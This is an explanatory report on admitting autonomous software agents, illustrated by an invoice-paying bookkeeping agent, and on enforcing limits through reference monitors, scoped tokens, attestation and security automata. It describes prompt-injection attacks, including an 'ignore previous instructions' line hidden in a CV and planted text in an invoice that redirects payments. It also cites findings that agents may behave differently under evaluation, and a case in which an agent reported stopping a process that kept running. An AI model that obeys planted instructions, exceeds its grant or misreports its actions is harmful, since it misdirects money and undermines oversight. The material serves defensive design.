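# Admitting Autonomous Software Agents to Secured Computing Environments and Enforcing Limits on Their Behaviour

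## What it means to admit an agent under constraints

Autonomous software agents are programs that choose their own sequence of actions towards a goal. Many businesses now deploy agents that combine a large language model, which generates text, with tools that read files, send email or move money. An organisation has to decide whether to admit such an agent to its systems, specify what it may do, and enforce those limits. Computer security researchers have worked on versions of this problem since the early 1970s, first for people who shared a machine and later for programs that arrived over a network.

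The agent acts for a person or a firm. Its environment is the systems and data it can reach. The controller is the party, together with its software, that decides whether the agent may enter the environment and on what terms. Admission is that decision and the grant of access that follows. Constraints are the controller's statements, in words a colleague would understand, of what it intends the agent to do or not do. Enforcing them is a separate job that begins with turning each constraint into a rule, a version precise enough for a machine to check, and continues as long as the agent is at work. A company can do one of these jobs well and another badly, for example by vetting an agent for weeks but never writing down the most important constraint.

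Much of the vocabulary is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, authorisation as granting access to certain information, and confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. For agents, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) also distinguishes grants from approvals. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by the user or a reviewer, that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. Access to a tool implies neither, since an agent may be able to call a function that nobody has authorised it to use.

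### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company hires a bookkeeping firm, and the firm supplies an agent that matches incoming invoices against purchase orders, emails suppliers when the figures disagree, and pays what the company owes. The company is the controller, and its ledger, mail server and payment system make up the environment. The bookkeeping firm chose the language model and wrote the software around it, and can change either without asking the company. The company therefore has full control of its own systems but little control of the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how the same loss of control occurs on a larger scale, as agents cross from one organisation into another and the available controls shift from any single organisation towards shared agreements.

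The company sets six constraints.

1. Pay only approved suppliers.
2. Pay no supplier more than €10,000 a day.
3. Send no personal data to unapproved addresses.
4. Send nothing after the company withdraws access.
5. Confirm every payment eventually.
6. Let nothing sent outside depend on the confidential ledger.

A clerk could understand all of these rules in one reading, but they differ considerably in how software can enforce them. Checking that a supplier is on the approved list takes one lookup, while checking the daily limit requires a running total of earlier payments. Personal data comes in too many forms for a simple test to catch all of it. The duty to confirm payments "eventually" has no deadline, so nobody can ever say that the agent has broken it. An email can reveal the ledger's contents without quoting any figures, for instance by offering early payment only in the months when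 the company has cash.

### How the agent works

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning. A second program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input for the model.

To process one invoice, the harness might start by giving the model its instructions, a list of tools and the text of the invoice. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, in this case to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The invoice bills for 40 units but the order has 36, so the model next calls the email tool to contact the supplier. The supplier replies with a corrected invoice, the harness adds the reply to the input, and the model proposes a payment. This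 sequence of actions is the agent's trace. The model has no direct access to the bank. It only outputs text, which other software may or may not act on, so the controller can add a check before an action is carried out.

Zhou and Zhang point out that in a conventional system, programmers fix in code which function calls which, and they keep that logic separate from data supplied by outsiders. An agent's flow of control is determined only at run time, from text that mixes instructions with outside information. So when the company admits the agent, nobody has a complete plan of what it will do. To check a supplier's new bank details, it might consult the company's directory, write to the supplier or search the web. These routes use different data and reveal different things to different people, and permission for one need not cover the others. Timing also matters because a payment that the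 agent queued on Monday can go out on Wednesday, after somebody has withdrawn its approval.

All of this can happen without an attacker. Reid and colleagues list ordinary failings of language models, including fabricating answers, losing track of long tasks and being sensitive to small changes in wording. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that an agent working as intended may still fetch data it does not need or share it with the wrong tool.

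### Prompt injection and the hijacked agent

Attackers can make matters worse through prompt injection, which means planting text in data that an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The equivalent for the bookkeeping agent would be a line of white text at the foot of an invoice, saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the agent should pay at once.

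In SQL injection, the older attack in the title, an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it runs the text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user typed as data. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because a model has no internal division between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote it. Training and filtering can lower the odds that an attack succeeds. He would rather designers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that outsiders can always trick into misusing its privileges, and use ordinary, non-AI means to limit what it can do.

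*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injection on industrial paperwork by hiding instructions in product documents. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded, and the rate for procurement tasks was 62.8%. Attempts to falsify the output succeeded most often, in 74% of procurement trials. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested agents from several model families without added defences, found a much lower average rate. A model acting as evaluator judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, and a simpler automatic check found 15.4%. The two studies used different tasks, attacks and definitions of success, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about which kind of agent is safer. Even the lower figure is far too high for a company to give an agent access to its payment system with the model as the only safeguard.

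There is less evidence about real attackers. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reported a search for planted instructions in a public web archive that holds two to three billion pages per monthly snapshot. Most of those found were pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants, or notices telling AI systems to keep out. The malicious cases were crude, but their number grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search left out most social media. It also could not cover messages sent to a company's accounts inbox, the most likely source of an attack on the bookkeeping agent.

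An agent that has accepted such an instruction still has its password. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call it the hijacked authorised agent. They write about shared scientific supercomputers, but the argument also applies to other secured environments. Authentication stops an impostor, and authorisation limits a known but untrustworthy agent to what its permissions allow. The hijacked agent passes both checks because it is the agent that the controller admitted and it holds those permissions.

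Li and colleagues give the agent four properties, which also apply to an agent that does a company's bookkeeping. It inherits its user's full credentials, so it doesn't need to break in. It can reach across projects, much as an invoice from one supplier can turn an agent with access to every supplier's records against another supplier. Its behaviour looks legitimate, since making payments is the bookkeeping agent's normal work. It also has a ready-made way to get data out, because if an outside provider hosts the model, every prompt leaves the company's network over an encrypted connection that the company has already approved. Checking identity is still worthwhile because it shuts out impostors and shows whose agent did what, but it can't establish whether the company wanted a particular payment.

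### The reference monitor

The standard answer, the reference monitor, dates from the early 1970s, when US Air Force planners wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, which did not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run programs. The planners therefore wanted the computer to check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. A checker of this kind counts as a reference monitor if it meets three requirements: the programs it controls cannot tamper with it, it checks every access, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the third, nobody has grounds for believing that it meets the first two.

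Each requirement rules out some tempting designs. If the bookkeeping agent can edit the list of approved suppliers, a check against that list cannot limit whom it pays. If it can pay through the bank's website as well as the payment tool, a check on the tool alone is not a reference monitor. A second language model that reviews each proposed payment may help, but no one can test it completely, and an attacker can also send it text designed to manipulate it.

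*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), named after the processor mode with full privileges, argues that language-model agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years but almost none of its protections. In experiments on three deployed command-line agents, one tool enforced a boundary that the next ignored, a resumed session accepted a forged record, and a process kept running after the agent reported stopping it. The paper concludes that any real defence must be a reference monitor outside the model. Tran and colleagues reach the same view from network security, because an agent open to manipulation cannot be relied on to block its own leaks. They caution that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. Judging what is too much takes some grasp of context. That is hard to reconcile with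 the demand that the monitor be small and fully testable, and I see no way to satisfy both completely.

### Least privilege

A reference monitor enforces whatever limits the controller gives it. The usual guide to setting them is the principle of least privilege, which says that each party should have the minimum access needed for its task. Schneider takes this principle from Saltzer and Schroeder in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), and adds that the minimum depends on the vocabulary available for writing the rules. An operating system's rules refer to files and processes, so the closest they may get to what the company wants is permission to write to the payments file. A rule that can refer to suppliers and sums can allow payments to approved suppliers up to €10,000 a day, which is much closer to what the job requires.

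The minimum access an agent needs is also hard to know in advance, because different plans for the same task need different access. David C quotes a stricter version of the rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied literally, this would prevent the bookkeeping agent from paying anyone, because it reads suppliers' emails and suppliers have no right to move the company's money. The company would have to separate reading emails from making payments, or accept some risk and check each payment from outside the agent.

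Limits on an agent protect an environment only against the behaviour they cover. Li and colleagues concede this about their own system, which compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of permitted conduct. If the profile leaves something out, the system does not count actions in that gap as violations.

### Admission control, and an older version of the problem

"Admission control" has a narrower meaning in computing clusters, which are groups of machines that run many programs at once. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters, an admission controller is code that intercepts requests to create, change or delete something. It runs after the system has authenticated and authorised the request and before the change is stored. Some controllers may modify the request, for example by filling in a default limit on processor use. Others only accept or refuse it, and a single refusal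 rejects the whole request. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) applies the term to every action an agent requests. It describes a function that takes the agent's recorded history and the requested action and returns a decision. Under the broader definition of admission, which covers the agent's entry and its grant of access, that function is part of enforcement.

In the cluster version, read requests bypass Kubernetes admission controllers altogether. A company should not copy this feature, because much of the danger for the bookkeeping agent begins with reading. That is how the agent takes in planted instructions, as well as the ledger figures that must not influence anything sent outside.

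Admitting a stranger's program under constraints first became a distinct research problem in the 1990s, with mobile code such as Java programs, which a computer fetched over a network and ran immediately. Schneider's example of a constraint from that setting is a ban on sending messages after reading files, which is similar to the company's worry about its ledger. Later sections return to two lines of work from the period. In proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a proof of good behaviour that the host can check. Security automata follow a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. Hosts in the 1990s had an advantage because a program's code determined what it could do, and they could analyse that code before running it. The company could read all the code in the bookkeeping firm's harness, but this would not tell it which supplier the agent will pay.

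## Deciding whether to admit an agent and what to grant it

Before giving the bookkeeping agent access to the ledger, the company can find out what software it consists of, who is responsible for it and how it behaves in tests. These checks don't guarantee good behaviour later, so the company needs to limit the agent's access enough that it could tolerate the damage if it has misjudged the agent.

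The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to vendors. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity. Much of the damage is possible because the organisation granted far more access than the job needed when it admitted the agent, and never reviewed that access again.

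### What the agent consists of and whom it acts for

The bookkeeping agent's parts come from several firms. A model provider runs the language model, the bookkeeping firm wrote the instructions and the harness, and some of the tools may come from third parties. A change to any part can change what the agent does, so the company should ask for a manifest signed by the bookkeeping firm. The manifest lists the model version, the instructions, the harness and every tool, with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) for each file.

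The signature shows that the firm issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is complete or that the parts are safe. *Model-Carrying Code* (Sekar, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2003), a paper on running untrusted programs, likewise objects that signing software helps only if the user already trusts the producer.

Next, the company needs a way to recognise the agent. A workload identity identifies a running program rather than a person. SPIFFE, a widely used framework, provides these identities as cryptographic credentials, and its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the program before issuing one. When the payment system receives a request with this credential, it can identify which program holds the key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own keys and an entry in a registry. They advise organisations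 to refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running.

If an agent logs in with a clerk's password, nobody can later show which of them made a payment, and financial transactions are among the cases where that proof matters most. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute on old security mistakes that agents are bringing back, describes this shortcut as common among individuals and firms.

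An agent's identity also doesn't establish on whose behalf it is acting. The bookkeeping firm operates the agent, but the company's head of accounts authorises it to spend the company's money. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may access your account, lets a person delegate part of their access to a program without sharing a password. Such a grant should name the operator, the agent and the person who delegated the authority. The log can then record that the bookkeeping firm's agent made a payment on behalf of the accounts department.

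The company can use remote attestation to check whether the program that holds the key is the one in the manifest. Protected hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads and signs them. The company compares these hashes with the manifest before it lets the agent in. The six agencies recommend that agents use this method to prove they are running expected and unmodified code.

Attestation leaves two large gaps in the invoice case. If an outside provider hosts the model, measuring the bookkeeping firm's harness doesn't verify anything on the provider's machines. Unless the provider offers its own attestation, the company has to trust the provider's claim that a version label still refers to the same model. The second gap is prompt injection. An instruction planted in an invoice changes the model's input without altering any files, so a hijacked agent still passes attestation.

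### Vetting the tools and testing the agent

Tools are the easiest part to examine because they are ordinary programs, but their descriptions are poor evidence because the tools' own developers write them. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how much a company could improve its admission decisions by collecting other evidence. It started with a tool's description, then traced the running tool's requests to the operating system, observed its effects in a mock environment, and finally analysed its source code. Explicit logical rules turned the findings into a decision. One rule denies any tool that can both run system commands and reach the network.

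The test set had eight benign tools and eight malicious variants that kept the original function and description but added hidden behaviour. The rules did best with the first three kinds of evidence, classifying 14 of the 16 tools correctly (88%). The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.86 for denials, which accounts for both missed malicious tools and wrongly denied benign ones. If each tool counts as either denied or not denied, the two figures imply that the rules missed two malicious tools and denied no benign ones. Source analysis exposed more risky behaviour, but it also led the rules to block more benign tools with powerful functions. That would be a nuisance for the company, because a tool that moves money will always look powerful. The sample is too small to predict an error rate for other tools, but it shows that a company can catch many malicious tools that it would admit if it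 read only their descriptions.

The company can also test the whole agent in a sandbox with copies of old invoices, some containing planted instructions. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, it would still complete 300 ordinary invoices without a fault about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 200 invoices a day, that rate would mean two faults a day on average. The calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones, and it doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the real ones to cause trouble.

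The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly capture real conditions. There are good grounds for turning away an agent that does badly in an evaluation, but a good result mostly shows that the agent can do the job under normal conditions.

Some developers also offer a behaviour certificate. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a proposed security framework for agents, defines this as a declaration of the tools, files and other resources that an agent may use. The developer can issue the certificate, or the organisation admitting the agent can inspect it and sign a certificate itself. Software loads the certificate alongside the agent and enforces it, for instance by allowing the agent to read certain files but write none. These limits are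 useful, but despite its name, the certificate contains no evidence about how the agent will behave within them. For example, a certificate that permits payments to approved suppliers gives no assurance that the agent will pay the right one.

### Programs that brought their own evidence

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) offered a much stronger answer to the same problem. It described how a host computer could verify with certainty that a program from an unknown producer was safe to run. The host publishes a safety policy in formal logic, and the producer attaches to the program a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy. From the program's code, the host derives a verification condition, a statement that guarantees the program is safe if it is true. The host then checks that the attached proof establishes this condition. This check is quick and mechanical, although finding a proof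 can be slow and may need human help.

Necula's main example is a short machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires the function to read only memory that it has a right to read and to return an integer. The host derives the condition instruction by instruction. If instruction *i* loads the contents of address *a* into register *r*, then

V(*i*) = readable(*a*) ∧ V(*i*+1)[contents(*a*)/*r*]

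The address must be readable, and whatever the next instruction requires must hold once the loaded value is in the register. Loops need an extra step because they can run any number of times. The producer states an invariant, a fact that holds on every pass. Here, the invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The proof must show that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required result at the end.

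The host needs to trust only its own policy and its small proof checker, regardless of who produced the program. If somebody tampers with the program, the proof normally fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is safe too. An earlier study, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), applied the method to packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without any further checks. Necula and Lee named generating the proofs as the main practical difficulty.

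That difficulty is where Sekar and colleagues started six years later. They observed that producers had mostly managed to prove that programs used memory and data types correctly, while users cared about which files a program opened and whom it contacted. In their scheme, the program arrives with a behaviour model, a compact description of the system calls it makes and their order. (This has nothing to do with a language model.) Write B(A) for everything the program can do, B(M) for everything the behaviour model describes, and B(P) for everything the user's policy allows. Before running the program, the host checks that

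B(M) ⊆ B(P)

so the described behaviour is within the policy. While the program runs, a monitor stops it if it departs from the description, which enforces B(A) ⊆ B(M). Together these give B(A) ⊆ B(P), the guarantee that the user wanted.

One example is a program that analyses web server logs. The user's policy bans network connections and writing to files, but the behaviour model includes both, because the program downloads a list of known attacks and saves its results. The checker reports the two conflicts before the program runs. The user can then refuse the program or relax the policy, for example by allowing temporary files and permitting network access only until the program reads something sensitive. Neither the user nor the producer has to guess what the other wants, and the user need not reveal the policy. The drawback is that a monitor has to watch the program for as long as it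 runs.

Nobody can supply a proof like Necula's for what the bookkeeping agent will do. His method requires every instruction to have a fixed meaning that is relevant to the policy. The code that runs a language model is short and stays the same whatever the model writes, while the output depends on billions of learned numbers and the input text. There is no established way to derive from these a statement about suppliers and payments that holds for every possible invoice. Parts of the policy, such as what makes a change of bank details genuine, also lack a formal definition. Even a perfect method could not prove a false claim, and the claim that an agent never follows planted instructions is false for the agents in the *INFUSE* benchmark, where almost a fifth of attacked runs were compromised. The bookkeeping firm could still prove that its harness handles memory safely, but that proof would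 not restrict whom the agent pays.

The 2003 approach carries over better to agents because it requires only that a monitor can stop the program, not that the program is predictable. The description is hard to write, though. Sekar and colleagues built theirs by recording test runs, and they expected a well-tested program to show new behaviour only rarely. An agent can reach the same goal in a new way at any time. A description drawn from its test runs would either make the monitor stop the agent constantly or be so loose that it amounted to a list of permissions, which is roughly what a behaviour certificate is.

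Several projects in 2026 required a proof for each action rather than for the program as a whole. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) cites Necula as its model. It requires the agent to state each intended action in a fixed format, and a solver then checks that the action, the current state and the safety rules are consistent. This check can mislead if the recorded state is incomplete. If the state omits whether a supplier is approved, the solver may find a payment consistent by assuming approval. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks one condition before each action and another after it, and requires each step to begin in the state where the last one ended. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proof accompanies every call. Automated provers or a separate agent can do the proving, which eases the old difficulty of producing proofs. The paper states explicitly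 that its method does not verify the model or inspect the agent's internals.

The checker's guarantees therefore hold for any agent, good or bad. When such a checker guards the payment system, the company deciding whether to admit an agent needs to know less about the agent and more about whether every payment goes through the checker.

### Granting access

The easiest way to limit the agent is to add the limits to its instructions, such as "pay only approved suppliers". This is worth doing because an agent given the rules will waste less time proposing payments that the bank would refuse, and because instructions can express things that no permission system can. But the model receives the instruction as text, alongside the text of the invoice, and may follow either. Neelou and colleagues rely partly on such security instructions, with tags that mark outside content as untrusted. They acknowledge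 that these methods depend on the model's own reasoning, which makes it hard to protect different models consistently.

If an agent's credential covers only approved suppliers, the payment system refuses payments to everyone else, whatever the model has read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to give the agent explicit "do-not-do" rules and also to set hard limits at the interfaces it calls.

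How much a credential protects depends on its scope and lifetime. The usual quick solution is an API key, a long string that a program sends with each request. According to NIST, such keys give broad access to a service, don't prove who is using them, and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short-lived token for one service and one task is much less useful to a thief. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an extension to OAuth, can also tie the token to a private key, so that whoever presents the token must produce a fresh signature with that key. This makes a stolen token useless by itself, but it doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, which has both the token and the key.

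NIST also mentions Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, which lets a program request something more specific than "access to payments". The company could use it to issue a token for one invoice, one supplier and one amount. An agent hijacked by an instruction hidden in that invoice could then not use the token to pay anybody else. This only works if the service that issues the token checks the details against the company's own records. If it accepts the agent's details unchecked, a hijacked agent can request a token for the payment the attacker wants.

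Agents often pass work to other agents, which then need the access to do it. A capability token is a signed statement that its holder may perform certain actions. In *Agent Control Protocol*, an agent presents such a token and proves that it has the matching private key. If the request also passes a policy check, the agent receives a second token that is valid for a single action. Another organisation can verify the first token with the issuer's published key, without trusting the issuer's internal systems, so this method suits an agent that comes from a supplier.

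The protocol also lets agents delegate without escalation. Each new token records the token it came from, and the checker accepts it only if every link in the chain permits no more than the one before. If P₀ is the set of permitted actions in the company's original grant, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

The main bookkeeping agent might hold a token for all supplier correspondence and give a helper agent one that covers emails to a single supplier for ten minutes. The helper can only pass on access within those limits. The six agencies also want organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating access without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

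Agents with narrow tokens can still do things together that no single token allows. If one agent may read the ledger and another may email suppliers, the first can pass the second a figure to send without either exceeding its token. The company therefore has to examine the agents' combined permissions when it decides what to grant.

Longer lists of limits usually go in a constraint profile outside the token. Li and colleagues use profiles that cover the data an agent may read, the network addresses it may contact, its tools, its running time and memory, and the movement of data between projects. They sign each profile and link it to the job number that the cluster's scheduler gives the running agent. A signature alone would stop an attacker from editing the profile, but not from swapping in a more permissive one properly signed for a different job. The link to the job number prevents this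 substitution, as long as the monitor looks up the profile by job number instead of accepting one from the agent.

### What NIST and the six agencies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still seeking input on agent identity and authorisation. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened a project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed to show how existing standards could apply to agents. The paper lists five areas: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the people who delegate authority, logging their actions, and tracking where their data came from. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, and SCIM, which creates and removes identities across several systems at once.

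Among the open questions in their paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how sensitive data becomes once an agent has combined it from several sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI". It offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. The centre plans a practice guide as its final product.

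The concept paper limits the first phase to uses inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over its agents, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The invoice agent doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the company has a contract with the bookkeeping firm, but the firm can change the agent without asking the company.

The six agencies give more definite advice in guidance that one of them, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced on 1 May. Besides the measures already described, they tell organisations to start with little access and extend it in stages, and to require a person's approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude paying suppliers.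 The guidance includes no measurements of how well its controls work, and the agencies don't claim that adopting all the controls makes it safe to use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks.

NIST notes that people who receive too many approval requests begin to approve them without reading. Attackers already exploit this by repeatedly sending login prompts until the victim taps "allow". A clerk who had to approve every lookup, email and payment would soon stop reading the requests, so the company should require approval only for payments.

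### The invoice agent's record and grant

The six agencies suggest that organisations first consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Much of invoice processing does not, because ordinary software can compare the quantities and prices on an invoice with those on the purchase order. An agent is useful when the figures disagree and somebody has to work out why and write to the supplier. A cautious company would admit the agent for that work, let it prepare payments, and have a clerk release them.

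The admission record should show what the company knew and what it could not check when it made the decision. The following example uses invented figures.

| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bookkeeping firm, with a named contact and a duty to announce changes | Contract and signed manifest |
| Authority | Head of accounts delegates invoice handling for three months | Signed delegation |
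| Model | Provider's name and exact version | Provider's label only |
| Harness and instructions | Hash of each | Attestation at every start |
| Tools | Order lookup, email and payment drafting, with versions and hashes | Vetting in a sandbox |
| Ordinary tests | 300 old invoices, no faults | Company's own test |
| Attack tests | 50 invoices with planted instructions, no faults | Company's own test |
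| Decision | Admit to correspond and prepare payments; a clerk releases them | Named approver and review date |

The attack result is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent that fell for 6% of such attacks would still resist all 50 about one time in twenty, and the company wrote the attacks itself. The model entry is the weakest in the table because the company can't confirm it independently.

The grant follows from the decision.

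| Access | Limit | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | The order for the current invoice | 15 minutes |
| Send email | The current supplier's approved address | 15 minutes |
| Prepare a payment | The current supplier, up to €10,000, to the bank account on file | One use, within 15 minutes |
| Release a payment | No access | – |
| Read the confidential ledger | No access | – |

A small program under the company's control takes each invoice from the inbox, checks that the order belongs to the supplier who sent it, and requests the tokens. The agent never chooses which invoice is current. Because the payment system takes the bank account from the company's own supplier file, the line of white text about new bank details can't change which account is paid. It might still cause the agent to draft a payment for the wrong amount, which is one reason the process includes a clerk.

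The grant enforces only some of the company's six constraints. It limits payments to approved suppliers. If the company withdraws access and the message fails to reach part of the system, the tokens still expire within 15 minutes, but a payment the agent has already queued needs separate handling. The €10,000 cap applies to each payment, so two payments of €6,000 would both pass. Enforcing the daily limit requires a running total kept outside the token. The grant does not make the agent confirm payments or recognise personal data in an email.

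Refusing the agent access to the ledger does much to enforce the sixth constraint, because the agent can't reveal figures it has never seen. Some information may still reach it indirectly. If the payment system rejects a draft with the message "insufficient funds", the agent learns something about the company's cash and could reveal it to a supplier. The system should send the agent a refusal without the reason, and give the reason only to the clerk.

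The company then signs the grant together with the manifest's hash and the identity of the running session. If the agent restarts with a different harness, the hashes no longer match and the payment system refuses its requests until someone has reviewed the change.

### When to decide again

The company needs to make a new decision when a change undermines the evidence behind the old one or gives the agent new powers. Replacing an expired key, restarting the same software or lowering a limit does neither. A new model version undermines the evidence, even if the provider describes it as an improvement, because the company tested the old version. The tool vetting and the limits on the tokens remain valid, so the company can repeat the tests and keep the rest of the record unchanged.

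When a tool changes, a company needs to check more than its description. The malicious variants that Ravindran and Deochake built kept the original descriptions, so comparing descriptions alone would not have revealed the change. Comparing hashes reveals a change in any tool that runs on the company's own machines. A tool that runs on someone else's server can change without any local file changing, so the company must either rely on the operator to report changes or keep the tool away from payments. A new description matters even if the code is identical, because the model reads it when choosing a tool. The six agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

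Adding a tool calls for reviewing all of the agent's tools together. A web search tool may be harmless by itself, but it lets the agent send anything it has read outside the company in a search query. Ravindran and Deochake describe accessing sensitive data and then the network as a typical case of two acceptable actions that become unsafe together.

The hardest change to catch is one that the provider makes to the model without changing its name. The company can run a few dozen saved test invoices every week, which would reveal a large change in behaviour but probably miss a subtle one. It also has to limit the number of full reviews, because if every minor update to the harness stops payments until a manager signs, the manager will soon sign without reading. NIST describes the same fatigue in people who approve individual actions. A workable approach is to rerun the tests automatically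 after any change to the software, and to call in a person when a test fails, when the agent gains a tool or permission, or when the company switches to a different model.

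## Which constraints a monitor can enforce

The tokens in the bookkeeping agent's grant can stop a payment to an unapproved supplier, but they can't make the agent confirm a payment. Better software would close only some of these gaps, because a monitor can base its decisions only on the agent's actions so far, and some constraints depend on more than that. In 2000, Schneider identified the limit on what a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a program. Later work showed that a monitor can enforce more constraints if it can hold actions back or add its own, and fewer if there are events it can't stop.

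### Schneider's argument

Schneider first defines a policy broadly, as a yes-or-no test on the set of all traces a program could produce, including infinite traces, since some programs never stop. A policy can require something of each trace, or something about how the traces compare with one another.

A monitor follows one run and stops the program just before a step that would break the policy. It has no information about other possible runs or the program's future steps. (Schneider leaves out tools that analyse a program's code in advance because they do have information about other possible runs.) A policy therefore has to meet three conditions before a monitor can enforce it.

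The monitor must be able to judge each trace alone. If Π is the set of traces and *p* is a test on a single trace σ, the policy *P* must have the form

*P*(Π) ⇔ *p*(σ) for every σ in Π

Schneider calls a policy of this form a property. The monitor also can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program might stop first. So if *p* rejects a finite trace τ, it must reject every way of continuing it:

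not *p*(τ) ⇒ not *p*(τσ) for every σ

And the monitor has to intervene at some definite moment, so a trace that breaks the policy must already break it after finitely many steps. With σ[..*i*] for the first *i* steps of σ,

not *p*(σ) ⇒ not *p*(σ[..*i*]) for some *i*

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Informally, it forbids some bad event, and every violation occurs at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards. For example, if a constraint forbids paying unapproved suppliers, the agent violates it when it pays one, and a later refund does not undo the violation.

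Schneider concludes that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. He doesn't claim they can enforce every safety property, and deadlines are one kind they can't enforce.

### Security automata

A monitor that enforces a safety property must store any information about the past that could affect its next decision. Schneider models this as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a rule for moving between them as the program acts. If the rule has no move for the program's next step, the monitor stops the program. His example policy, which bans sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states.

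| State | Program is about to read a file | Program is about to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow, and move to "File read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Suppose the bookkeeping agent emails a supplier, reads the ledger and tries to email the supplier again. The automaton starts in a state that allows the first message. Reading the ledger moves it to the bottom row, where it blocks the second. The automaton only needs to store whether the agent has read a file, not which file it read or what it tried to write.

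The daily payment limit needs a running total for each supplier, so its automaton has a separate state for every possible combination of totals. Listing those states in a table would be impractical, but a program can store the totals as numbers and test them before each payment. Schneider allows an automaton infinitely many states, though he expects real policies to need only modest memory. *VIGIL* (2026) builds a monitor in this tradition for language-model agents. It checks the whole sequence of tool calls against rules about their order, using an automatic solver for each decision.

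### Duties without a deadline

The duty to confirm every payment eventually isn't a safety property. If the agent pays an invoice and then performs a million lookups without confirming the payment, its next action could still be the confirmation. A monitor therefore never has grounds to intervene, and stopping the agent would only guarantee that the payment is never confirmed.

For the same reason, Schneider holds that a monitor can't enforce availability, if availability means that nobody waits forever for a resource. In online commerce, for example, once a customer has paid, an automaton can refuse every step by the seller other than providing the service. But the seller can still stop acting altogether, and the customer then gets nothing.

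An auditor with a finished log has an easier job than a monitor, because the log shows whether a confirmation came. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves that, for some duties, software can classify every finished trace correctly, but no monitor can enforce the duty as events arrive. Any such monitor either lets through a trace that may end with the duty unmet or interferes with one that would have complied. The company can therefore find missing confirmations in its records even where it couldn't have prevented them.

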